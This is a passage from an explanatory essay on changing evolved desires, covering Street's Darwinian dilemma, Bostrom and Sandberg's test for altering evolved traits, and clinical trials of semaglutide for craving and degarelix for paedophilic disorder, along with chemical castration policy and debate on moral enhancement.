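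People don't have to adopt that aim now, but Hanson warns that keeping their present values can make those values less common over time. Suppose a woman builds a bridge that benefits everyone and has fewer children as a result. If her public spirit is partly inherited, or if she would have taught it to her children, there will be fewer people like her in later generations. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer in the future. He sees no way to prevent this change except to stop evolution, or nearly stop it. That would take a powerful government over the whole of civilisation, which he thinks would risk slow decay and not be worth it.

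Hanson's prediction depends on selection acting in the same direction for a very long time. Culture can change what people value within a generation, and people without children can pass on their values by teaching or writing. He replies that a cultural habit will also decline eventually if the people and institutions that carry it don't reproduce themselves. He allows that pursuing descendants might also serve other values under some stable conditions, but he expects those conditions to be hard to maintain.

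Even if Hanson is right about the future, it doesn't follow that people should change what they value now. A woman who loves Bach has no reason to stop just because people who care only about descendants will one day outnumber people like her. But if she wants others to enjoy Bach in a thousand years, the prediction gives her a practical reason to teach children to play his music.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

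Omar judges his craving by other things he values, but evolution influenced those too. The philosopher Sharon Street thinks this raises a serious problem for realists about value, who hold that some things are worth wanting regardless of anyone's attitude toward them. Forrester's proposal that some desires fit their objects better than others is most naturally read as realist.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street begins with the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they have reason to care for their children, and ancestors who thought so would have left more descendants. Darwin speculated that if humans had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

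Street then asks realists how this influence is related to the independent truth about value. If they say it is unrelated, selection could have led people to roughly the right values only by an extraordinary coincidence. If they say that selection favoured people who could recognise the truth, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks a different scientific explanation is better. Ancestors who valued their children looked after them, and the children survived. This explains why the attitude spread, whether or not it was correct.

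Street concludes that what is valuable depends on people's own evaluative attitudes. The argument therefore implies that Omar should judge his craving by the rest of his attitudes, not that he should distrust everything he values, since there is no independent standard that those attitudes could fail to match.

The realist David Enoch has replied that a match between people's values and an independent truth about what is good need not be a coincidence. Selection led people to value what helped their ancestors survive. If survival is generally good, many of those values would be roughly correct even though nobody had detected the independent truth. Enoch's account also allows for mistaken values, because what helped ancestors survive may now be harmful, as with sugar, or may always have been bad for someone else, as with hostility to outsiders.

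Enoch assumes that survival is good, which is the kind of belief Street has called into question. He can answer that no one can defend a basic way of forming beliefs without relying on it at some point. For example, we can't show that eyesight is reliable without looking at anything. But the comparison is imperfect, because eyesight evolved partly because it let animals detect predators that were really there, whereas Street's explanation of parental love doesn't include any truth about value. Enoch's reply seems to show that realism is consistent with evolution, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't already think that survival is good.

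The dispute makes little difference to Omar, because a realist can tell him that his health is worth more than another packet of biscuits, and Street can tell him that he cares more about his health. The dispute matters more for the contented murderer. If all of his attitudes support killing, Street's view seems to imply that he has no reason to change, and she has accepted a similar conclusion about an imaginary, perfectly consistent Caligula. A realist can say that the murderer is wrong about what is worth wanting.

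### A test for altering evolved traits

Omar still has to consider whether removing his craving might do some harm he hasn't foreseen. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg propose testing this kind of worry by asking why, if a change to an evolved trait would really be an improvement, people haven't evolved that way already.

Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer to the question of why evolution hasn't already made a proposed improvement. Conditions may have changed, so a trait that was once useful no longer is. People may want something other than what raises fitness, such as a longer life rather than more children. Or selection may have been unable to produce the improvement. Their example of this is the appendix, which can become fatally inflamed. A slightly smaller appendix might become inflamed more easily, so selection could have kept it from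 shrinking even if people would be better off with none. A surgeon can remove the whole appendix at once, without going through the smaller sizes.

If none of these answers applies, the trait probably has an unnoticed benefit, and altering it is risky. The test is for hidden harms, so people have to decide what counts as an improvement before they use it. Even if a pill removed a desire without side effects, losing the desire may itself be harmful. For example, someone who no longer felt thirsty would have to remember to drink.

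Omar can give all three answers. Sugar is now easy to get, and he sits at a desk all day. He wants to be healthy at 70, but selection acts only weakly on illnesses that usually come after people have had their children. Sugar has been cheap for perhaps ten generations, which is very little time for human tastes to adapt. So the test gives him no strong reason to fear a pill.

Omar has more reason to weaken his craving for sugar than to abolish it. Sweetness still helps make food appealing to people who are ill or very old, and he would probably be sorry to feel no interest in his daughter's birthday cake. Since wanting and liking can occur separately, the best pill might leave him able to enjoy a biscuit and content to stop at one. Drugs that reduce appetite, such as semaglutide, come fairly close to this, but they also reduce appetite for other foods. He should also try not keeping biscuits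 in the house, which costs nothing and might make the pill unnecessary.

A young lawyer gets a promotion but can't enjoy it because a friend got a better one. She would like a pill that stopped her from caring about her rank. Conditions have certainly changed since her ancestors' time. They could compare themselves only with people they met or heard about, while she can look up the most successful lawyers in the world. Her aims also differ from what raises reproductive fitness, since she would rather be content than admired.

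But losing the desire for status could have serious hidden drawbacks. People with a poor reputation still find it harder to get work, friends and partners. Concern for what others think also discourages people from being lazy or cruel. And if Rayo and Becker are right, comparing ourselves with others gives us information. A lawyer who never noticed how her colleagues were doing might blame herself for losing clients in a recession, or credit herself for her success in a boom.

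The desire for status may also support other desires. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* describes a hypothetical mind in which an unconscious part seeks health, sex, status and power, and gives the conscious part whatever interests will help it get them. A man might become fascinated by number theory because mathematicians can win admiration, yet sincerely say that he loves it for its own sake. If his status rose enough by other means, he might suddenly find the subject pointless. One reader objected that too few people gain status from mathematics to explain how much effort people put into it. The model is speculative, but if it is right, a drug that suppressed the desire for status might also remove interests that seem unrelated to it.

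An ideal pill would leave those interests alone, but the lawyer would still live among people who cared about rank. If everyone took the pill, she would lose less by taking it, because nobody would look down on her for having a modest job. If others didn't take it, she would do better with a pill that made her compare herself with fewer people, or with a long break from professional websites.

A grieving widow wants her husband back. She listens for his key in the door, then remembers that he is dead. The conditions in which grief evolved have changed much less than those in which the taste for sugar did, since death is still permanent and people still depend on each other. But natural selection may have been limited in what it could produce. In *The Nature of Grief* (1999), the psychologist John Archer explains grief as a by-product of attachment. Distress at being apart makes people search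 for those they love, which is useful when a child is lost. The same distress is useless after a death, but selection might not have been able to remove it without weakening people's attachments to the living.

A pill that the widow took only after the funeral could avoid that problem, so the test does not rule it out. She might still refuse it. Her wish that her husband were alive is like Gandhi's concern for other people, because it does not depend on whether she will go on having it. She may also feel that a month of misery is a fitting response to losing someone she loved for thirty years. A narrower pill could stop only her listening for the key and leave her wish that he were alive.

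The case for even that pill is weak in the first weeks, when the pain may ease without help and she is still getting used to living alone. It is much stronger if the yearning is just as intense several years later and keeps her from working or seeing her friends. American psychiatrists diagnose prolonged grief disorder in adults only if at least a year has passed since the death. A real drug would have to leave her other attachments alone. Otherwise, she might stop listening for the key and also stop wanting to ring her children.

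## Semaglutide, a medicine that weakens appetite and craving

Omar wanted a pill that would stop him craving biscuits, and his doctor may be able to prescribe something close. Semaglutide weakens appetite and comes as a weekly injection, under the brand names Ozempic and Wegovy, or a daily tablet, Rybelsus. US regulators approved it for type 2 diabetes in 2017 and for weight loss in 2021. *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy* (Ryan and Savulescu, 2025) cites a two-year trial of 304 overweight adults, in which those who took Wegovy lost an average of 15.2% of their body weight, compared with 2.6% for those on a placebo.

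Premise 3 of the argument for the pill is that the pill removes one desire and nothing else. Semaglutide doesn't do that, so Omar needs to know what else it might change.

### Hunger and temptation

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the small intestine and some brain cells make. It is a GLP-1 receptor agonist, which means that it activates the same receptors as the hormone. It helps the body produce insulin when blood sugar is high. It also makes the stomach empty more slowly, so people feel full for longer, and it acts on parts of the brain that signal hunger and fullness.

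But Omar eats his biscuits after dinner, when he isn't hungry, so a medicine would have to reduce eating for pleasure to help him. A 2026 study in *Nature* examined this kind of eating in mice, according to *Oral small-molecule GLP-1 drugs penetrate deep into the brain to suppress cravings* (2026), an announcement by NIH, the US health agency that funded the work. Researchers at the University of Virginia edited the mice's genes to make their GLP-1 receptors more like human ones. They then gave the mice orforglipron or danuglipron, two drugs with smaller molecules than semaglutide. The drugs activated areas that researchers already knew about, but also the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain involved in desire. Activating this region reduced dopamine release in the reward system while the mice were eating for pleasure.

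The study did not test semaglutide. Earlier research had found that the drug reduces hunger-driven eating through other parts of the brain. A fall in dopamine also does not show that the mice enjoyed their food less. If Robinson and Berridge are right that dopamine produces wanting rather than liking, the mice may have lost some of their urge to eat and still enjoyed the taste. A drug with that effect on Omar would let him enjoy one biscuit without wanting the rest of the packet.

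### What people mean by "food noise"

Many users say that these medicines quiet their "food noise", which a journalist has defined as "constant rumination about food". Oprah Winfrey used the phrase when she praised the drugs. The philosopher Michael Greer (2026), in *Food unease*, points out that the term has no agreed medical definition distinguishing it from normal hunger. Some nutrition scientists connect it with food cue reactivity, the tendency to want food after seeing, smelling or thinking about it. Madeline Ward, a critic whom Greer cites, thinks the term treats ordinary enjoyment of food as a medical problem.

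The phrase probably covers several different experiences. A woman who can't follow a conversation because she is thinking about the leftovers in the fridge has a problem like the one Mimi has when she passes the house where she used to buy heroin. A man who spends the afternoon looking forward to dinner with his family has no problem. His mind returns to dinner as Nora's returns to tea, and a drug that ended such thoughts would take away part of what it is to want dinner.

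### Three trials with people who drink heavily

Researchers began testing these drugs for alcohol problems after patients with diabetes or obesity unexpectedly lost interest in drinking while taking them, according to the 2026 editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*. The trials that followed are useful evidence about a pill for bad desires because they show whether a medicine can weaken an addictive craving and how far treating one appetite affects another.

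For *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) recruited 48 people who were neither seeking treatment for their drinking nor trying to cut down. Half received low weekly doses of semaglutide for nine weeks, and half received a placebo. Before treatment and again after eight weeks, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to 50 minutes. They then had two hours to drink as much as they liked, up to a safety limit.

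Semaglutide did not affect whether people chose to drink in the laboratory or how long they waited. Among those who drank, the people on semaglutide drank less. The effect was medium to large, but only 25 participants had complete results. In everyday life, the semaglutide group reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days when they drank, but the number of days they drank did not clearly change.

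The largest trial took place in Copenhagen. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, enrolled 108 people with obesity who wanted help with their drinking. A nurse gave each participant a weekly injection of either semaglutide or salt water for 26 weeks. Participants wore blindfolds and headphones so that they couldn't identify the semaglutide pen by its click. Both groups could also have up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which covered motivation, craving and how to avoid relapse.

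At the start, participants averaged about 17 heavy drinking days out of 30, defined as days with at least 60 grams of alcohol for a man or 48 grams for a woman. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points in the semaglutide group and 26.4 points in the placebo group. After adjusting for differences at the start, the estimated effect of semaglutide was a fall of 13.7 points, or about four days a month (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 22.0 points). Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo. A blood marker of alcohol use also fell in the semaglutide group but not in the placebo group, so the difference was not limited to participants' own reports.

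In the third trial, Joseph Schacht and colleagues at the University of Colorado gave semaglutide tablets or a placebo to 50 people who wanted treatment. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026), a medical news report, describes the results. Semaglutide did not significantly change the main measure, which was how strongly participants craved alcohol when the researchers provoked craving in the clinic in the sixth week. It did reduce heavy drinking days, and it reduced everyday craving during the last four of the eight weeks of treatment.

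In all three trials, people on semaglutide drank less on the days when they drank. Only the Copenhagen trial found a clear fall in total drinking. Neither trial of the injections found a clear increase in days without alcohol, although the Copenhagen trial came close. The medicine may therefore do more to help people stop after a few drinks than to keep them from starting.

Semaglutide's failure to reduce craving in the clinic is some evidence against one explanation of how it works. On Robinson and Berridge's theory, reminders of a drug set off bursts of wanting. If semaglutide weakened that response, participants should have craved alcohol less when the researchers tried to provoke craving. But the trial was small and measured this craving with a single question. Some evidence also supports the explanation. In an earlier trial, Klausen and colleagues found that exenatide, a drug of the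 same class, reduced the brain's response to reminders of alcohol, although it did not reduce heavy drinking overall.

Some of the improvement may come from people's expectations. In the trial of the tablets, participants on the placebo were more likely than those on semaglutide to guess correctly which treatment they were taking, and someone who knows he is taking a placebo may not expect to improve. That trial also relied on participants' own reports of their drinking, without a blood test to confirm them. In the Copenhagen trial, five people left the placebo group because they had been prescribed semaglutide elsewhere.

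Researchers also don't know whether the medicine reduces drinking by acting on the reward system, by causing weight loss or by making people feel sick. In the Copenhagen trial, 57% of people on semaglutide reported nausea, compared with 7% on the placebo. Klausen and colleagues think nausea probably doesn't explain the reduction, because it usually passed. People on semaglutide who lost more weight tended to cut down more on heavy drinking. But in the tablet trial, semaglutide reduced heavy drinking even though weight change did not differ significantly between the groups, so weight loss is probably not the whole explanation.

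### How the medicine differs from the imagined pill

Semaglutide only weakens a desire, while the imagined pill erases it. The people who took semaglutide in Copenhagen went from about 17 heavy drinking days a month to about five, but someone who has improved that much may still have to resist a craving every evening.

"Weakens" may not be the right word either. A reader who had taken Ozempic for a year replied to the philosopher Uku Tooming's essay *The risks of erasing our desire with Ozempic*. He said that his desires were as strong as ever but that he needed much less to satisfy them: half a steak or less, a couple of bites of ice cream, one glass of wine instead of half a bottle. This fits the finding that people drank less once they had started. But he was very satisfied with the drug, and other users describe losing interest in food altogether.

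Semaglutide can weaken desires other than the one a person takes it to weaken. A man who takes it to lose weight may find that he no longer cares for the bottle of wine he shares with his wife on Fridays, although he was content to want it. It is hard to say how far this effect extends. Among the 13 smokers in the trial by Hendershot and colleagues, those on semaglutide cut down more than those on the placebo, but Klausen and colleagues found no such effect among 31 smokers. In the trial of the tablets, cannabis users also used it less often on semaglutide, but there were only 11 of them, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

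A drug for Mimi's craving would be risky if it suppressed dopamine in general. *Mechanisms of GLP-1 in Modulating Craving and Addiction*, a 2025 review, reports that in studies of stimulant drugs, medicines in semaglutide's class mainly reduced the surge of dopamine that the stimulant caused, without eliminating the normal background level. This is somewhat reassuring, but heroin is not a stimulant, and none of the three alcohol trials tested whether semaglutide helps people addicted to heroin.

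The most serious worry about side effects is that semaglutide might take away pleasure as well as craving. Ryan and Savulescu list anhedonia, the loss of the ability to feel pleasure, as a rare side effect. Greer reports that some users stop enjoying food, feel disgusted by things they used to like or no longer want to cook. In the Copenhagen trial, 24% of the semaglutide group developed an aversion to food, compared with 2% of the placebo group.

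The trand results for general mood are more encouraging. Hendershot and colleagues found no effect on depression scores. Klausen and colleagues found that psychological health improved slightly more with semaglutide than with the placebo, although overall quality of life did not. These results are reasons to doubt that the medicine commonly makes people miserable. But someone could report good mood on a questionnaire and still have stopped looking forward to Sunday lunch.

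The benefits also last only while people keep taking the medicine. According to Greer, there is little evidence that they can keep the weight off after they stop. Regained weight suggests that appetite returns, but only indirectly, since weight also depends on how much energy people use. It is unclear whether the medicine would keep reducing drinking in the long term even for people who stay on it, according to Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption*.

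Semaglutide's temporary effect is a drawback for someone who wants to be rid of a craving for good, but it makes Omar's decision easier to reverse than Larry's or Faith's. He can take the medicine for several months, stop, and compare the two ways of living while he still remembers both. He should probably not decide only while taking it, when he may care too little about the meals he is missing, or only in the middle of a craving. If he prefers life with the medicine at both times, he has better evidence than the imagined pill could give him, because after taking that pill he could no longer consult his old desire.

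The arithmetic used for Ruth's smoking also shows how much the other differences could matter. Suppose that biscuits are worth 4 to Omar and the health he would gain by giving them up is worth 7, but his craving has a strength of 8, so he eats the biscuits and gets 4. The ideal pill would give him 7. Semaglutide halves the craving, so he gives up the biscuits, but resisting the remaining craving takes away 1. He gets 7 − 1 = 6, which is still clearly better than 4. If nausea takes away another 1 and he loses 2 because he no longer enjoys meals with his family, he is left with 3 and would have been better off with the biscuits.

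### Whether a weaker desire makes people freer

Ryan and Savulescu argue that semaglutide can promote autonomy, a person's ability to live by her own aims. They contrast it with Antabuse, which makes people feel sick if they drink, and with stomach surgery, which can make people feel sick if they eat too much. Those treatments often leave the desire in place, where it can still take up most of a person's attention. They say semaglutide removes the unwanted desire and so "enables a person to choose their own desires". Like Frankfurt, they think that freedom depends partly on having the desires one wants.

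The argument is persuasive for people like the Copenhagen volunteers, who sought help with their drinking. It applies less clearly to the people Hendershot and colleagues studied. HMP Global Learning Network's *Semaglutide Reduces Cravings in Adults with Alcohol Use Disorder* quotes the researchers as saying that these people drank less "absent volitional attempts to reduce drinking". Some of them may have been content with how much they drank, as Frankfurt's willing addict is content with his drug. They agreed to take the medicine, but it could weaken their desire to drink whether or not they wanted it to.

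So semaglutide seems to make people freer only when it happens to weaken the desires they reject. A patient who chooses to take it can't choose which desires it will affect. The man who loses interest in his Friday wine has lost a desire he wanted to keep, and under Frankfurt's theory he has a reason to regret it.

The contrast with Antabuse is also less sharp when semaglutide causes nausea. If a patient leaves her dinner because the smell makes her feel sick, the drug is working on her much as Antabuse works on a drinker. Ryan and Savulescu's argument is strongest for people whose nausea passes and who can then walk past a bakery without thinking about it.

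Some critics call the medicine an easy way out. Ryan and Savulescu reply that it still takes effort, since users need to watch what they eat, exercise and put up with side effects. That is true, but it wrongly suggests that an effortless treatment would be worse. Nora has never wanted heroin, so avoiding it takes her no effort, and nobody thinks less of her for that. If Omar could lose his craving without effort, he could put the effort he now uses to resist biscuits into something more useful.

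### Using imagination instead

Tooming describes Eugene, who strongly desires chocolate cake and ice cream whenever he comes across them and finds it hard to control his weight. Tooming accepts that cravings can feel to Eugene like an outside force, but objects to treating desire in general as a disease. He sees desires as one of the main ways people care about things, because a desire shapes what a person does, notices and enjoys. Someone who erases his desires may lose part of his outlook on the world. Tooming recommends that people use their imagination to reshape their desires.

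This account fits some of Eugene's desires better than others. If he loves baking for his friends, that desire probably expresses what he cares about, and he would lose something if a drug removed it. His craving for a third slice of cake may express as little of what he cares about as the urge of Watson's squash player to hit his opponent. A medicine that weakened only the craving would barely change Eugene's outlook. The danger is that semaglutide might weaken his love of baking too.

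Imagination may still be worth trying first, because it is cheap and has few side effects. Whenever Eugene sees a cake, he could picture how heavy and sleepy he feels after eating too much of it, much as Kelly would bring the taste of the milkshake to mind in Brandt's procedure. Tooming thinks such training can produce more lasting changes than the medicine. The reader who had taken Ozempic complained that the essay gave no evidence for this. One study it cited concluded only that making images of food less vivid might help reduce cravings.

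The Copenhagen trial suggests that people don't have to choose between working on their desires and taking a drug. Heavy drinking fell substantially even in the placebo group, whose members had therapy that dealt with craving. Therapy may not explain the whole fall, since people often seek help when their drinking is at its worst and might have cut down anyway, and the trial had no group without therapy for comparison. But the people who had both therapy and semaglutide did better. Eugene might find it easier to practise new habits while the medicine keeps his cravings weak. The trial did not test whether such habits last after people stop taking it.

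### The wish to be thin

Ryan and Savulescu assume that a patient's wish for a smaller appetite is really her own. Greer doubts this, arguing that social pressure has shaped the desire to lose weight and that this desire is hard to separate from prejudice against fat people. She also objects to comparing appetite to alcohol addiction, because hunger is a normal bodily response. Researchers she quotes point out that doctors may praise a fat patient for avoiding food in ways they would treat as a disorder in a thin one.

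To test what doctors say about food noise, suppose two patients, one fat and one thin, both say that food now disgusts them and that they have stopped eating with their families. Both have lost the same pleasure, though a doctor might reasonably worry more about the thin patient's weight. A doctor who congratulates the fat patient without asking whether she misses that pleasure is paying attention only to her size.

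Greer thinks people should aim for what she calls food ease, a comfortable relationship with food that will feel different for each person. In the opposite state, food unease, hunger and eating are unpleasant or intrude on the rest of life. She argues that constant talk of miracle drugs and food noise can cause unease even in fat people who never take the medicine, because they learn from it to see an ordinary appetite as a symptom.

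She may well be right about the effect of such talk. But if food ease depends on how a person feels, semaglutide could increase it for some people. The woman who couldn't follow a conversation because of the leftovers in the fridge might feel comfortable around food for the first time in years, while another who enjoyed her meals until she began the injections might become less comfortable. So Greer's idea seems more useful for judging how the medicine affects a particular patient than as a general reason to avoid it.

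A wish is not mistaken just because it has a social origin, as Larry's case showed. A patient could ask herself whether she would still want to lose weight if nobody ever commented on her body. If her knees hurt when she climbs the stairs, she probably would. If she only wants strangers to stop staring at her, the strangers are at fault, but she may still sensibly decide to lose weight rather than wait for them to change.

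Health can give people a reason to take semaglutide that has nothing to do with fashion. Ryan and Savulescu cite a trial of 17,604 people with heart or artery disease who were overweight or obese. Semaglutide reduced the overall risk of events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease by 20%. They accept that weight alone is a poor measure of health, so a fat patient who is otherwise well has less to gain.

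Freeman and Emerick, in *Ozempic, Coerced Weight-Loss, and Threats to Rationality*, focus on people who don't want to take semaglutide. Some patients already have to lose weight before they can have certain operations, and doctors could start to expect them to take such a drug first. Freeman and Emerick also fear that doctors will regard fat people who refuse it as irrational. A doctor who thinks a patient is irrational may take her less seriously when she describes her symptoms or pain.

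But refusing can be rational. Suppose a woman's weight causes her no trouble, and she loves cooking with her daughter and eating what they have made. The medicine would do little to satisfy her present desires and might weaken one she values. By the rule Gandhi followed, she should turn it down.

If her surgeon then refuses to replace her hip until she has taken semaglutide, she may agree, but only because she wants to walk without pain, not because she wants a smaller appetite. The surgeon may have a good reason for the condition if losing weight would make the operation safer, and he should explain the risk to her. If weight loss would not make it safer, he is making her give up a desire she endorses to get treatment she should be able to have anyway.

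## Drugs that suppress sexual desire to prevent abuse

A court that orders a man to take a drug that suppresses his sexual desire is mainly protecting other people, whereas a surgeon who requires weight loss before a hip replacement can claim to be protecting the patient. The clearest example involves paedophilic disorder, a recurrent sexual attraction to prepubescent children that causes distress or has other bad consequences. Acting on the attraction would mean abusing a child, so the desire is bad even if the man is content with it.

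Not everyone with pedophilic disorder commits an offence, and many people who abuse children don't have the disorder. *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* (Landgren, Malki and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that about half of those prosecuted have it. Men with the disorder who offend generally report that they struggled with their urges for ten years first, which leaves time for treatment.

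### The Swedish trial of degarelix

Landgren and colleagues tested degarelix, a prostate cancer drug that cuts testosterone to the level of a castrated man within three days. They recruited 52 men with paedophilic disorder through a Swedish helpline for people troubled by their own sexuality. The men were 36 on average, and five said they had been convicted of a sexual offence involving physical contact. Half received injections of degarelix and half a placebo.

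No validated measure of risk exists for men without a conviction, so the researchers built a score from 0 to 15, with five parts worth up to three points each. Four parts covered factors that predict reoffending in convicted men, and the fifth was the man's own estimate of what he might do if he were sure he wouldn't get caught. A comparison group of men of similar ages typically scored 2.

| Average score | Degarelix: start | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | Placebo: start | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
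|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (0–15) | 7.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Paedophilic disorder | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Sexual preoccupation | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Poor self-regulation | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Low empathy | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Self-rated risk | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

After two weeks, the total had fallen by 1.8 points more with degarelix than with the placebo (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.2). After ten weeks, the difference was 2.2 points. Chance is unlikely to explain these results, but the researchers had decided beforehand that only a fall of 5 points would be clinically significant. Only the men who started with a score of 10 had a fall that large, and just three of them received the drug.

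Two men on degarelix were hospitalised for increased suicidal thoughts, and one of them had reported such thoughts before the trial. Rates of depression did not clearly differ between the groups, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference. Eleven of 25 men on the drug had raised liver enzymes, compared with two of 26 on the placebo.

### What the men said about losing the desire

At ten weeks, 15 of the 26 men given degarelix denied any sexual attraction to minors, compared with three of the 26 given the placebo. In interviews, 20 men on the drug described good effects on their sexuality, and 23 described bad effects on their bodies. Fifteen said they would like another injection, and nine said they would not. Overall quality of life did not clearly improve.

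Some prisoners who take similar drugs also describe relief. Belinda Winder, a psychologist who has evaluated the drugs' use in English prisons, remembers a man who was amazed that he could follow the plot of a film. Before he took them, sexual images had gone round in his head all the time, according to Il Giornale's *Dal 2028 farmaci anti-libido ai detenuti per reati sessuali in Gran Bretagna*.

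But 11 of the men on degarelix also reported bad effects on their sexuality. Only 11 of the 52 men in the trial were attracted exclusively to prepubescent children, so most had other attractions that the drug could suppress. In a later analysis, *Effects of Testosterone Suppression on Desire, Hypersexuality, and Sexual Interest in Children*, Landgren, Olsson and colleagues found that sexual desire in general had fallen significantly after two weeks. Degarelix may well suppress a husband's desire for his wife as well as his attraction to children, whereas the imagined pill would remove only his attraction to children.

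### Why a lower score may not mean fewer offences

Most of the fall in the score came from two parts that largely measure sexual desire. A man scores zero for sexual preoccupation, for example, if his general desire for sex is low enough. A drug that suppresses desire will therefore reduce the score even if it doesn't make him less likely to abuse a child. Self-regulation and empathy, which might stop him from acting on a desire, hardly changed.

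The score also relies heavily on the men's own reports. Nearly all of those on degarelix had a reaction at the injection site, compared with one man on the placebo, so many could probably guess which treatment they had received. Those who guessed degarelix may have expected to improve and reported that they had. The trial used temporary identification numbers to encourage honesty, but staff also explained that they had to notify the authorities if they suspected a child was in danger.

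A trial that counted offences would have to be much larger. Suppose that 4% of untreated men would abuse a child within a year and that the drug would halve this. These figures are invented; *Risk Factors for Sexual Offending in Self-Referred Men With Pedophilic Disorder* (Wittström, Långström and colleagues, 2020) describes the real risk among such patients as largely unknown. With 26 men in each group, we would expect about one offender on the placebo and 0.5 on the drug, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need more than 1,100 men in each group. They would also need a way to find out about the offences, since by one estimate only 1% of people who sexually abuse children are prosecuted.

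Degarelix therefore seems to weaken the desire, often to the relief of men who wanted help with it. It probably sometimes prevents abuse, but the trial can't show how often.

### The use of these drugs on offenders

The usual legal term for this treatment is chemical castration, although its effects are generally reversible. CNA's *What is chemical castration and can it reduce reoffending?* reports that South Korea, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Poland allow courts or other authorities to impose it on certain sex offenders, while Denmark, Germany and Sweden have allowed it only with the offender's agreement. South Korea became the first country in Asia to make it compulsory in 2011. It limits treatment to 15 years, while Indonesia limits it to two.

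Other places make the drug a condition of early release from prison. In Alabama, some people convicted of sexual offences against children must start taking it before they are paroled and continue until a court decides they can stop. A Thai law that took effect in 2023 lets offenders leave prison early in exchange for an injection, though Thailand describes the scheme as voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *What is chemical castration?*.

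In England and Wales, treatment is voluntary and prisoners can stop at any time. The scheme began with a pilot at one prison in 2007, according to the BBC's *Chemical castration for sex offenders to be trialled in 20 prisons*. Prisoners can take either of two main kinds of drug. SSRIs, which doctors normally prescribe for depression and anxiety, can reduce intrusive sexual thoughts, and anti-androgens reduce testosterone or its effects. The drugs are meant to accompany psychological treatment, which can deal with other causes of abuse, such as a desire for power over people.

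*Medical Management of Problematic Sexual Arousal for People With a Sexual Conviction* (Winder, Grubin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 years of this work. Nottingham Trent University's summary of the research, *Challenges and progress in the medical management of problematic sexual arousal* (2026), reports that scores for sexual compulsivity fell by around 30% among prisoners who began medication, and that about 38% of them improved by a clinically significant amount. These figures don't come from a randomised comparison. Prisoners who volunteer may be unusually determined to change, and some may hope that a good report will help them get parole. Researchers are now setting up a randomised trial of the SSRI fluoxetine (Prozac).

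Ministers have sought to expand the use of these drugs before the evidence supports doing so. In 2025 Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary, said she was exploring whether to make them compulsory for some offenders. In an answer to Parliament that September, the minister Lord Timpson confirmed plans to extend the service from four prisons to twenty (Ministry of Justice, *Sexual Offences*, 2025). He also acknowledged evidence that anti-androgens have serious medium- and long-term side effects.

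The Guardian's *Thousands of sex offenders in England and Wales could get chemical castration* (2026) reported that by August 2026 ministers were reconsidering whether to make the drugs compulsory, but still wanted more prisoners to volunteer, partly to relieve overcrowding. Winder told the newspaper that about 3,750 current prisoners might be suitable and that a wide rollout could begin in December 2028. Before that, the scheme is due to expand from ten prisons to twenty in November 2026, according to GBC's *'Constructive discussions' with UK over measures being explored to tackle sexual offences* (2026).

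### Alan Turing

English officials have confidently used hormones on an offender before, to suppress a desire that harmed nobody. In 1952 a court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for a sexual relationship with another man. To avoid prison, he accepted probation that required him to take oestrogen for a year to suppress his sexual desire. The drug made him impotent and caused his breasts to grow. He died of cyanide poisoning in 1954. The coroner ruled his death a suicide, which some people dispute, and nobody can show what part the treatment played.

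Parliament decriminalised private sex between two men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967. The government apologised for Turing's treatment in 2009, and he received a royal pardon in 2013.

The court could have argued for treating Turing much as a court today might argue for treating a man who had abused a child, on the grounds that the desire leads to crimes and the drug weakens it. The argument failed in Turing's case because his partner was willing and the crime had no victim. A child cannot consent to sex, and abuse often does lasting harm. That difference would remain even if the public disapproved of both men equally. As with later attempts to change sexual orientation, the state mistook its disapproval of a desire for evidence that the desire was harmful.

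Turing also agreed to the treatment. If a signature on a consent form were enough, he would have had no complaint about the drug.

### Douglas and Harris on the freedom to do wrong

Philosophers call the use of drugs to try to improve people's motives "moral enhancement". In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Thomas Douglas argues that people may sometimes use biomedical means to give themselves better motives. He focuses mainly on emotions that interfere with good motives, such as a strong aversion to a racial group or an impulse towards violence. He sees no convincing objection to a person weakening such an emotion if they can do so safely and choose to for good reasons. He doesn't claim that anyone should be forced to do it.

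John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that people need the freedom to do wrong. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris thinks that someone who can't do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, and that a world of such people would have lost something valuable. He also doubts that drugs are a good way to improve anyone. A racist's hostility usually depends on false beliefs, which call for education and argument. A drug that dulled strong aversions might also dull justified ones, such as the aversion to cruelty.

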